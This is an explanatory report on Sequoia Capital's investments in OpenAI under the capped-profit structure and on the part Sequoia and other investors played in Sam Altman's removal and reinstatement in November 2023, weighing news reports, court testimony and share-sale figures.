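# Sequoia Capital's investment in OpenAI and its role in the November 2023 board crisis

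## OpenAI's capped-profit structure and Sequoia's purchases of 2021 and 2023

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, has held a stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2021. Neither company appears to have disclosed the size of the stake. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Sequoia was one of the investors who wanted him back. Much of the public information about how Sequoia acquired its stake and what it did during the crisis comes from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

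A venture capital firm pools money from outside backers and buys stakes in young private companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. Most of Sequoia's money comes from universities, foundations and other nonprofits, according to *Pat Grady*, the firm's profile of one of the two partners who now lead it. The other is Alfred Lin, according to *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, from the technology news site The Information. Sequoia's earlier investments include Airbnb, DoorDash and Zoom.

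Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and left the nonprofit in control. Sequoia bought a claim on that subsidiary's future profits in 2021.

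Sequoia had known Altman for much longer than that. His first startup, Loopt, made a mobile phone service that showed users which people and places were nearby. Sequoia and another venture firm, New Enterprise Associates, backed it, according to Y Combinator, the startup programme Loopt joined in the summer of 2005. In 2012, the banking company Green Dot agreed to buy Loopt for $43.4 million in cash, including $9.8 million to retain key employees (Ohanian, 2012, *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M*). Altman later worked at Y Combinator and left in 2019 to run OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Sequoia's investment in Loopt is not evidence of why it bought into OpenAI.

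### Who controlled the company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and they knew of no existing legal form that would let them raise that much while still serving the mission. In March 2019 they announced a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners share in its profits. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

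The nonprofit's board therefore had control, and its task was to pursue the mission. OpenAI LP's main fiduciary duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organisation's principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put such terms in large purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. As an example of how investors could lose out, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race that made safety hard to prioritise, even if investors then received reduced payouts or nothing.

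Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, which OpenAI said included decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

It is harder to establish how strictly OpenAI defined a financial interest. The board of March 2019 had eight members, of whom three (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) worked for the company. A fourth, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that was among the first investors, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a foundation's investment counted as its founder's interest. Altman has long said that he owns no OpenAI equity, but Fortune (2025) reported that he once had a "quite insignificant" indirect stake through a venture fund that Sequoia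 backed and that had links to Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokesperson said the stake was less than a fraction of one percent and had already been sold. A stake that small would have given Altman little motive, but it does qualify the claim that he never had a financial interest.

OpenAI later ran its business through a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and carried the same priorities into the company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out its members' rights. Not For Private Gain, an open letter about OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes a clause under which the duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Under the agreement, the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all of its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything.

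Heise online reported in *Investments are donations* that OpenAI attached a warning to these terms on its website, saying investors could lose all their money and would be wise to think of it as a donation. OpenAI's stated reason was that nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI. The exact wording of Sequoia's contract with OpenAI does not appear to be public, but OpenAI described these commitments as binding on all investors. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI still called the nonprofit "the governing body for all of OpenAI" and described its related organisations as legally bound to its mission. Sequoia made both of its early purchases under that arrangement.

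### How the profit cap worked

The profit cap was the most that an investor could ever receive. OpenAI expressed it as a multiple of the money invested, so that

maximum payout = amount invested × cap.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have reached $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

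The 100-fold cap, the best-known fact about the structure, applied only to OpenAI's first round of investors, but people often describe it as a general rule. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, for example, says that any profit above 100 times the original value went to the nonprofit under the old rule. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance and expected later rounds to get lower multiples as the company progressed and the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that when Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months after the announcement, OpenAI said Microsoft was not part of the first round and declined to disclose Microsoft's cap.

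Later terms seem to have been much tighter. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. A cap of nine times the investment would limit the return on $10 million to $90 million. The post concludes that OpenAI was better described as negotiating caps with its investors than as having a single capped-profit rule.

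The effect of the cap depended on the price an investor paid as well as the multiple. Suppose an investor bought in when OpenAI was worth $14 billion and accepted a cap of nine times the investment. Leaving aside any new shares, the investor's claim would reach its limit once OpenAI had generated about $126 billion in value, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. An early investor with a cap of 100 and a far lower entry price had much more room for gains. A low cap could therefore limit a late investor's returns within a few years if OpenAI did very well.

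OpenAI also appears to have loosened the caps later. The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged when the post appeared. If the increase compounded, a cap would double in roughly four years and grow about sixfold in ten, so it would constrain long-term investors less over time. The increases had little time to matter, because OpenAI replaced capped interests with ordinary stock in its October 2025 recapitalisation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

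### What a buyer of employees' shares received

A company can take on a new investor in two ways. In a primary round, the company sells new shares and receives the money, which it can spend on things like computers. In a secondary sale, an existing holder sells shares and keeps the money. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which many holders, usually employees, may sell at one set price. All of these deals produce a valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the shares sold, so journalists tend to conflate them in headlines.

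Between 2021 and the company's talks to raise $40 billion, current and former OpenAI employees sold nearly $3 billion of shares in secondary sales. Mascarenhas, in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, called this total unusually large for such a young company. Strictly speaking, employees under the capped-profit structure held profit-participation units, which were rights to a portion of OpenAI's future profits, and investors bought these units in 2023.

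It is not publicly known whether a buyer of such units had the same cap as a direct investor. OpenAI stated in 2019 that it capped employees' returns too, so the units presumably carried some limit. But a cap based on a multiple of money invested is awkward to apply to employees who received units as pay and invested nothing, and the forum post on the profit cap describes the workings of employee equity as unclear.

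OpenAI could have handled the cap on a sale of existing units in at least two ways. The cap could have stayed with the units, limiting the buyer to whatever payout the seller had left. If the units could pay out no more than $100 million in total, a buyer who paid $10 million for them would get at most a tenfold return, whatever multiple applied when OpenAI first issued them. Alternatively, OpenAI could have treated the buyer as a new limited partner and negotiated a new cap based on the purchase price. Public information doesn't show which approach applied to Sequoia, so neither the 100-fold figure nor Altman's "single digits" can safely be used to calculate what Sequoia stood to gain.

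### Sequoia's entry in 2021

Sequoia Capital's OpenAI page gives the milestone "Partnered 2021" and names four of the firm's partners: Alfred Lin, James Flynn, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. Sequoia's profile *Alfred Lin* lists the investment as "Growth (2021)", as does Grady's profile. Sequoia uses "Growth" for investments in more established companies, whereas it first backed Airbnb and DoorDash at the seed and early stages. The firm does not give the amount, price or seller.

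In October 2022 The Information reported that existing OpenAI shareholders had sold stock in 2021, in a previously undisclosed deal, to investors including Sequoia, Tiger Global Management, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Several people with knowledge of the deal told its reporters that the price implied a valuation of nearly $20 billion. Fortune (2023) repeated the account in January 2023 but kept the phrase "last year", which would date the sale to 2022. This is probably a copying error, since the original report and Sequoia's website both point to 2021.

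The Wall Street Journal reported a different price in January 2023, saying that OpenAI's most recent tender offer, in 2021, had valued the company at $14 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023). This account does not identify the buyers, so the tender offer and Sequoia's 2021 purchase could be two different transactions.

Both newsrooms described sales by existing holders. In its coverage of the 2025 Midas List, Forbes magazine's ranking of venture investors, BusinessDay put Lin's 2021 investment in OpenAI at a valuation of $14 billion, the price of the tender offer. These details are somewhat better evidence than the date. The most likely explanation is that Sequoia did buy in the tender offer and that reporters heard two different valuations for a single deal. This is still an inference, because BusinessDay's figure could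 derive from the Journal's reporting rather than from Sequoia, and OpenAI's shareholders could have sold twice in one year at different prices.

Sequoia appears to have first invested in OpenAI in 2021 by buying shares from existing shareholders. Reports put OpenAI's valuation in that sale at either $14 billion or nearly $20 billion. The money went to the sellers, so the purchase gave Sequoia a stake without funding OpenAI. No reliable figure for the amount Sequoia paid has emerged.

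### The share sale of April 2023

Work on the next sale began in the autumn of 2022, alongside OpenAI's talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft. In January 2023 the Journal reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), that the venture firms Thrive Capital and Founders Fund were discussing buying at least $300 million of shares from existing holders such as employees, at a valuation of up to $29 billion. ChatGPT had been released only weeks before, and OpenAI still had little revenue.

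When the sale closed, The Information described it as a tender offer that let some of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees exchange their profit units for cash at a valuation of about $27 billion. Its reporters could not learn the size of the sale, but TechCrunch reported in late April that it was just over $300 million, at a valuation between $27 billion and $29 billion. Reuters repeated TechCrunch's figures in Babu's *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*, which corrected an earlier version that gave the amount as $10 billion or $10.3 billion. The mistaken figure is similar to the $10 billion that Microsoft had invested in January in a separate transaction. The corrected headline still calls the sale a "funding round", although the money went to employees.

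A month later, Business Insider reported that employees had sold a larger total, $495 million of shares in the same price range, according to a summary of the story, *OpenAI's Recent Share Sale For Employees Was 65% Larger Than Previously Reported* (Mohamed, 2023).

Published accounts also differ on who bought the shares. Bharat Express, reporting on the sale in April 2023, included Tiger Global among the buyers and described the shares as new, whereas the other accounts describe a sale by employees. Reuters, drawing on the New York Times in February 2024, listed four firms, not including Tiger Global. The summary of Business Insider's story has a third list, which is explicitly incomplete.

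| Buyer | Bharat Express | Reuters | Mohamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | yes | yes | yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | yes | yes | yes |
| Thrive Capital | yes | yes | not listed |
| K2 Global | yes | yes | not listed |
| Tiger Global | yes | not listed | not listed |
| Founders Fund | not listed | not listed | yes |
| Khosla Ventures | not listed | not listed | yes |

Sequoia is on all three lists, but Tiger Global's part in the sale remains uncertain. Its absence from a list is weak evidence that it did not buy, and a list that includes it may have repeated its name from the 2021 sale, in which The Information had named it as a buyer.

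None of these accounts breaks the total down by firm, but the total still limits what Sequoia can have bought. Dividing the price of the shares by the value of the whole company gives the fraction that changed hands:

$300 million ÷ $27 billion = 1.1%.

At $29 billion, the top of the price range, the result is 1.0%. All the buyers together therefore acquired about 1.1% of OpenAI, and Sequoia, one of several buyers, acquired less. If Business Insider's figure of $495 million is right, the fraction rises to between 1.7% and 1.8%, which is a more cautious upper limit on Sequoia's share. These percentages measure a claim on OpenAI's economic value, subject to whatever cap applied. They don't measure voting power, because the nonprofit's board controlled the company regardless of how many units an investor held.

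The ceiling applies only to that sale, not to Sequoia's whole stake, which also includes whatever the firm bought in 2021. Judging by OpenAI's overall valuation, and ignoring any new shares issued in between, that earlier holding had roughly doubled in value by April 2023 if Sequoia bought at a valuation of $14 billion, or risen by 35% to 45% if it bought at $20 billion. Another employee sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, was pending when the board removed Altman that November, and OpenAI completed it in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

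## What Sequoia and other investors did between Altman's removal and his return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in a video meeting at noon on Friday, 17 November 2023. It announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but gave no examples. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman had not been in the meeting, and he resigned a few hours later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

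Investors had almost no warning of Altman's removal and no real chance to object beforehand. *Sam Altman is said to be discussing return to OpenAI* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, New York Times) reports that many of them, including Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Sequoia, learned of it a minute before the announcement or after the news was public. *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* (Wall Street Journal) says that Microsoft, Thrive and others heard "minutes before".

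Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder, was visiting the record producer Rick Rubin in Malibu that morning. He told Stern (2025), in *The New World*, that he came out to a missed call from Altman and about 20 from two of Thrive's partners, and that "we just immediately went to war". According to Shontell (2023), in *The rise of Joshua Kushner*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, recalled phoning Kushner within an hour of hearing the news. He expected a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he could help, and the two spoke around the clock for the next five days. Both accounts flatter Thrive, and both men gave them after Altman had won, but they are first-hand accounts from named people. Nobody at Sequoia appears to have given one.

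By Friday evening, Altman and Brockman were trying to set up a new AI company, three people told Metz and colleagues. Alfred Lin of Sequoia posted on X that he looked forward to "the next world-changing company" the two would build. His post, which was about a new company rather than a return to OpenAI, appears to be the only public statement a Sequoia partner made about the crisis while it was going on.

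### From Saturday's talks to Tuesday's agreement

By Saturday, investors and other supporters of Altman were pressing the four remaining directors to bring him back, six people told Metz and colleagues. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft and other investors to restore Altman*, the investors also wanted a new board and were reviewing a list of possible directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Altman had told investors that he also wanted a new board if he came back, as well as a new governance structure, the Journal reported.

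Some employees were thinking of quitting if Altman was not back by the end of the weekend, according to a Reuters report carried by Stabroek News, *Ousted OpenAI CEO Altman discusses possible return, mulls new AI venture*. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman but then hesitated, according to Oreskovic's running summary of the crisis, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023). Bloomberg's sources said the directors had considered stepping down but were balking. One leading investor was confident of removing the board and reinstating both men before the weekend was over, according to a Financial Times story copied by Unique Tokens, *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*. Forbes reported that investors were also considering harsher methods, including lawsuits.

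On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to meet its executives. Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted the board to resign. The talks stalled over who should sit on the board and what its role should be, according to a Bloomberg report that the Hacker News commenter mirzap quoted at the time.

That evening the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. In a memo to staff, the directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

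On Monday, the venture firms kept pressing for Altman's return, while nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported, citing two people, that some of the firms were still exploring a lawsuit. The article did not identify those firms. It named Sequoia among the firms whose investments were in danger, but this does not show that Sequoia was considering legal action.

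Text messages from Tuesday's negotiations became evidence in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reported that Altman spent part of the day discussing possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott. By evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had removed him. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith thought Summers "too risky", Altman asked whether Microsoft could accept the plan, and Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Nobody from Sequoia or the other venture firms took part in the exchange.

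Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman's return, Mollman reported in *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The pending sale of employees' shares was soon back on track, according to a person familiar with it cited in Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

### What the press reported about Sequoia

Most of what is known about Sequoia's private role comes from three reports published during the first weekend. One source told The Information that Tiger Global belonged to an investor group pushing the board to reinstate Altman. A second source said that Sequoia had "separately" been talking to Altman about his next steps, including a possible return, and had been encouraging Microsoft executives to help bring him back. Calling this a joint campaign by Sequoia and Tiger Global simplifies The Information's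 account, which did not place Sequoia in the group or describe it as lobbying the board.

CNBC's *OpenAI investors push to bring Altman back as CEO* (2023) also relied on one person for its claims about Sequoia. This person said the firm was in contact with Altman and would support him and Brockman in whatever they chose to do, whether they returned to OpenAI or created a startup. The person also said Sequoia had told Microsoft that it would support efforts to bring them back. In this account, Sequoia played a more passive role than in The Information's, promising to support an effort rather than urging someone to start or lead one.

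Three people told the Financial Times that major investors "including Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital" had been in touch with Microsoft and Altman over the weekend to explore possible next steps. Sequoia declined to comment. The Financial Times also said that "other venture funds" were hedging by promising to support Altman whatever he did, which was the position CNBC's source had attributed to Sequoia. The reports may reflect different conversations, or the Financial Times may not have known what Sequoia had said about a new company.

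These reports support some claims better than others:

- Sequoia's contact with Altman and with Microsoft is the best supported, because all three newsrooms reported it from their own sources.
- The claim that Sequoia wanted Microsoft to help restore Altman, or offered to support such an effort, rests on one anonymous person at each of two outlets. The two could be the same person, in which case the second report adds little.
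- Sequoia's willingness to support a new company rests on CNBC's one source, but Lin's public post makes it much easier to believe.

There seems to be no report that Sequoia itself demanded the board's resignation. The Financial Times attributed that aim to OpenAI's investors in general, so Sequoia may not have shared it.

IBTimes UK retold CNBC's claims about Sequoia, and The Japan Times (2023) ran Bloomberg's story about the other investors, so neither is separate confirmation. Neither Bloomberg nor the Journal named Sequoia as part of the campaign, and the Journal said only that "other investors" supported it. This is consistent with a supporting role for Sequoia, though reporters may have had better sources at other firms.

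Many of the people talking to reporters had reasons to want Altman back. Investors stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, and news that powerful backers supported Altman put pressure on the board. A venture firm also had a reason to look loyal to a founder whose next company it might want to fund. The board's side said much less, though one person familiar with it told the Journal on Sunday that directors had lost trust in Altman's communications gradually, not over any single incident.

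Some of the investors' predictions were also wrong. The weekend ended with a new interim chief executive and Altman on his way to Microsoft. A person involved in the effort told the Financial Times that "the whole board" would resign, but D'Angelo stayed on. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the same sources' forecasts and their accounts of how strong their position was. They cast less doubt on the claim that Sequoia spoke to Altman and Microsoft, since either could easily have denied it.

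### Why an investor could support both a return and a new company

Altman's return to OpenAI would have protected the money that investors had already put into it. If he had started a new company instead, their OpenAI stakes would have given them no claim on it, and they would have had to buy shares in it separately. Staff leaving to join him would also have reduced the value of their OpenAI stakes.

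Suppose a firm held OpenAI units worth $100 million, and they lost 80% of their value when Altman's supporters left. If the firm then put $20 million into the new company, that investment would have to grow to $100 million to make up for the $80 million loss. For a firm with a large stake in OpenAI and a small one in the new company, Altman's reinstatement was clearly the better outcome.

However, investors in a new company might have negotiated ordinary shares, a board seat and no profit cap. Altman had told friends that week that it was ridiculous for OpenAI's major shareholders to have no say in its governance, according to The Wall Street Journal. Investors with little or no stake in OpenAI had more to gain from a new company, because OpenAI's decline would have cost them less.

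Altman could not fully pursue both a return to OpenAI and a new company, but an investor could promise to support him in either. Money for a new company would be needed only if the talks with the board failed, but the promise of it could help the talks succeed by showing the board that Altman had an alternative. It also made it easier for him to walk away, which was a risk for investors who mainly wanted to save an existing stake. Metz and colleagues reported that investors who supported reinstatement were also willing to invest in a new company. None of the reports on Sequoia mentions an amount or terms, so its offer may have been no more than a general assurance.

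Microsoft's announcement on Sunday night that Altman and Brockman would run a research team there largely removed the second option. As Beltran pointed out in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (2023), the venture firms would have no new company to invest in. She named Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive as the likely losers. After the announcement, Altman's return to OpenAI was the only outcome that clearly protected them.

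### How Sequoia's part compared with that of other investors

| Investor | Reported part in Altman's return | Reported position on a new company | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Led the effort | Nadella promised to support whatever Altman did next, then hired him | Several newsrooms, court exhibits and testimony |
| Thrive Capital | Helped organise the effort | No specific report | Several newsrooms, Kushner's and Lightcap's later accounts |
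| Tiger Global | Belonged to the investor group pressing for his return | No specific report | Anonymous sources at three newsrooms |
| Khosla Ventures | Wanted him back | Would back him | Vinod Khosla's public post |
| Sequoia Capital | Talked to Altman and Microsoft, and encouraged or offered to support his return | Would support him | Anonymous sources at three newsrooms, Lin's public post |

Microsoft and Thrive had the leading roles. The Journal reported that both were "helping orchestrate" the effort, and one person told the New York Times that Microsoft was leading it. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions about new directors and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. His testimony suggests that Microsoft had a smaller role than the earlier reports described, but he gave it while Musk was suing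 Microsoft over its influence on OpenAI.

Thrive had a larger stake to protect than most of the venture firms. The Journal called it OpenAI's second-largest shareholder. Shontell put its early 2023 investment at nearly $130 million, and Stern at $150 million. If this was Thrive's purchase in the April share sale, it bought between two fifths and half of the reported total of just over $300 million, and Sequoia and the other buyers together bought at most about $170 million. Thrive's share would be between 26% and 30% of Business Insider's larger total of $495 million.

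Unlike the evidence about Sequoia, the evidence about Tiger Global places the firm inside the investor group. An early version of Bloomberg's story, copied in WebJosh's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO*, attributed Tiger Global's involvement to only one person. Bloomberg's later version cited "people with knowledge of the matter", and CNBC and The Information each had its own source. Tiger Global declined to comment.

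Khosla Ventures was the clearest about its position. In a post on X that Bloomberg quoted, its founder, Vinod Khosla, said the firm hoped Altman would return to OpenAI but would support whatever he did next. CNBC's source attributed almost the same position to Sequoia, but Lin's public post covered only the new company.

Altman later gave much of the credit to people outside these five firms. Fortune (2025) reported that in a January 2025 blog post he singled out Ron Conway, a veteran startup investor, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and wrote that OpenAI would probably "have fallen apart without their help". Sequoia had invested in Airbnb, but nothing in the coverage suggests that Chesky was acting for Sequoia.

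## What power the investors had and what brought Altman back

No investor in OpenAI could vote to reinstate Altman, because only the nonprofit's board could appoint or dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had a seat on it. Investors could still make the board's decision harder to sustain, and Microsoft could do this far more effectively than Sequoia.

### Board seats and votes

Venture firms usually get board seats or voting power in the companies they back (Reuters, via Carrier Management, 2023). OpenAI's venture investors had neither. According to *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023), Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had no actual control because they had bought in through tender offers and had no board seats. The tender offers only partly explain this, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars directly in OpenAI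 and had no seat either.

Mathews had also reviewed investment materials from earlier in 2023. They did not appear to contain anything like a key-man clause, which gives investors certain rights if a named person leaves. Such a clause might have given Sequoia a right to enforce when the board dismissed Altman.

Microsoft did have one fairly important formal right. According to a June 2019 internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the court records, "Major Decisions" needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so the other partners, who had together contributed about $176 million, could not outvote it.

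GeekWire's examples do not include dismissing a chief executive, and Microsoft does not appear to have invoked the right during the crisis. Sequoia's position was probably weaker than Microsoft's, because it had bought from existing holders and its money may not have counted in such a vote.

### The threatened lawsuits

By Monday, 20 November, some of the venture firms were considering going to court. One of the two people who described the plans to Mathews expected several firms to contribute to the effort, but it was unclear what they would allege. A person at one venture fund told the Financial Times that "legal action could come as soon as tomorrow", in a story carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

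The investors' most obvious legal claim was that the directors had breached their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe that duty to the company and its shareholders. In a 2018 term sheet for prospective investors, OpenAI wrote that its directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. Investors had signed agreements accepting that the mission came first. OpenAI's operating agreement also replaced the directors' default duties with a primary duty to that mission, according to *Not For Private Gain*.

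An investor could have tried a contract claim instead. Delaware law allows partnerships and limited liability companies to remove fiduciary duties by agreement, but not the implied duty to deal in good faith. Courts use that duty to fill gaps in a contract, but an investor would have had difficulty finding a useful gap in agreements that warned investors the board might sacrifice their returns. An investor would also have had difficulty suing over harm to the nonprofit itself, because state attorneys general, not investors in a subsidiary, normally enforce a charity's purposes.

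Two law professors reached similar conclusions in Carrier Management's story. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said that "there is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor", and that employees therefore had more leverage than the venture firms. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives companies wide latitude to make business decisions that turn out badly. He noted that Apple had once fired Steve Jobs. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) called OpenAI's structure "highly bespoke", which suggests investors would also have had few close precedents.

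No investor appears to have sued over Altman's removal, and his return on Tuesday night took away the main reason to do so. Even a weak lawsuit can put pressure on directors, who may face legal bills and questioning under oath, but there is no sign that the threat of one changed any director's mind. The board was still refusing to resign late on Monday, after several news organisations had reported the threat.

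### The pending share sale

The venture firms had more influence through a share purchase they had not yet completed. Thrive was leading a deal to buy employees' shares at a valuation of at least $80 billion, according to Clark's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*. Other reports put the valuation at $86 billion, about three times that of the April sale. An employee whose units were worth $1 million in April could therefore hope to sell them for about $3 million, if the terms allowed selling them all.

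That money depended on buyers who had agreed on a price while Altman was running the company. Mathews reported that the deal would probably not go ahead without him. Employees could work this out, so the pending sale gave them a reason to want Altman back even if Thrive never made an explicit threat.

It also gave them a reason to act together. If many colleagues left, those who stayed would hold claims on the profits of a much weaker company, so even an employee with no strong opinion of Altman might have preferred his return. Others may have acted out of loyalty or anger at the board, and the available evidence does not show how much money mattered by comparison.

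The sale went ahead in February 2024, after a delay that Bloomberg attributed to Altman's removal. The law firm WilmerHale was still reviewing the removal at the time, according to a New York Times story quoted by OODA Loop. The buyers therefore paid the price reported before the crisis without waiting for the review's findings.

Thrive had the most control over this source of pressure because it was leading the purchase. Nothing in these reports suggests that Sequoia could decide whether the sale went ahead.

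### The employees' letter and Microsoft's offer

On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". By 5:10 pm Eastern time, 738 of about 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that the total had reached 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day.

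One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted as a director to remove Altman. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, still had a majority, so the board kept its formal power after he changed his mind. In a later deposition, a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had stopped supporting the removal. "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed," he replied, according to Heath, in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. His answer, which did not mention investors' demands, is the most direct evidence of why a director changed position.

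A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether employees who had signed the letter threatening to resign would actually do so. Microsoft's offer to hire them made that much riskier.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk, and soon added that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and had the papers ready to file on Monday, GeekWire reported. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, covering employees' pay and unvested equity. Nadella later confirmed the figure in a deposition. Heath reported a text in which Lightcap put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion if Sutskever's vested shares were included.

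Divided equally among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, although the actual amounts would have varied widely. The total is more than 80 times the $300 million that buyers reportedly paid in total in the April share sale. No venture investor in OpenAI is known to have offered support close to this scale.

Employees could find work elsewhere. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. But Microsoft had committed to hiring anyone who wanted to join Altman and Brockman, so employees could leave together and keep working for the same people. OpenAI also depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, as Mathews's colleague Jeremy Kahn wrote that weekend, so the board would have struggled to rebuild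 the company without Microsoft's help.

Microsoft never had to hire the staff. Nadella testified that doing so "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that seeing them join a competitor would have been worse. He said publicly that he would support Altman at either company, and Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff put heavy pressure on the board, even though Microsoft had not made anything conditional on Altman's reinstatement.

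### The WilmerHale review and the 2026 testimony

OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale to examine the old board's actions and Altman's leadership. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The finding about the board's discretion is further evidence that a lawsuit by investors would have been weak.

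The review may not have been fully independent. GeekWire reported that Altman's own proposal for a new board had Bret Taylor overseeing the investigation. McCauley said in a deposition that she had doubted whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director. She also recalled, with some uncertainty, that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. These doubts mainly affect the finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They matter less for the finding that the old board acted within its powers, because that finding did not favour Altman.

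At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Also at the trial, Piedmont Exedra reported, McCauley said she had joined the board believing that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", although the structure also required its leaders to keep the board informed.

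McCauley was largely right about formal pressure. Investors could not vote the directors out and had little prospect of winning in court. But OpenAI's structure could not stop employees from leaving, and few of its other assets would have kept their value without them. McCauley also testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the two men helped to organise the revolt.

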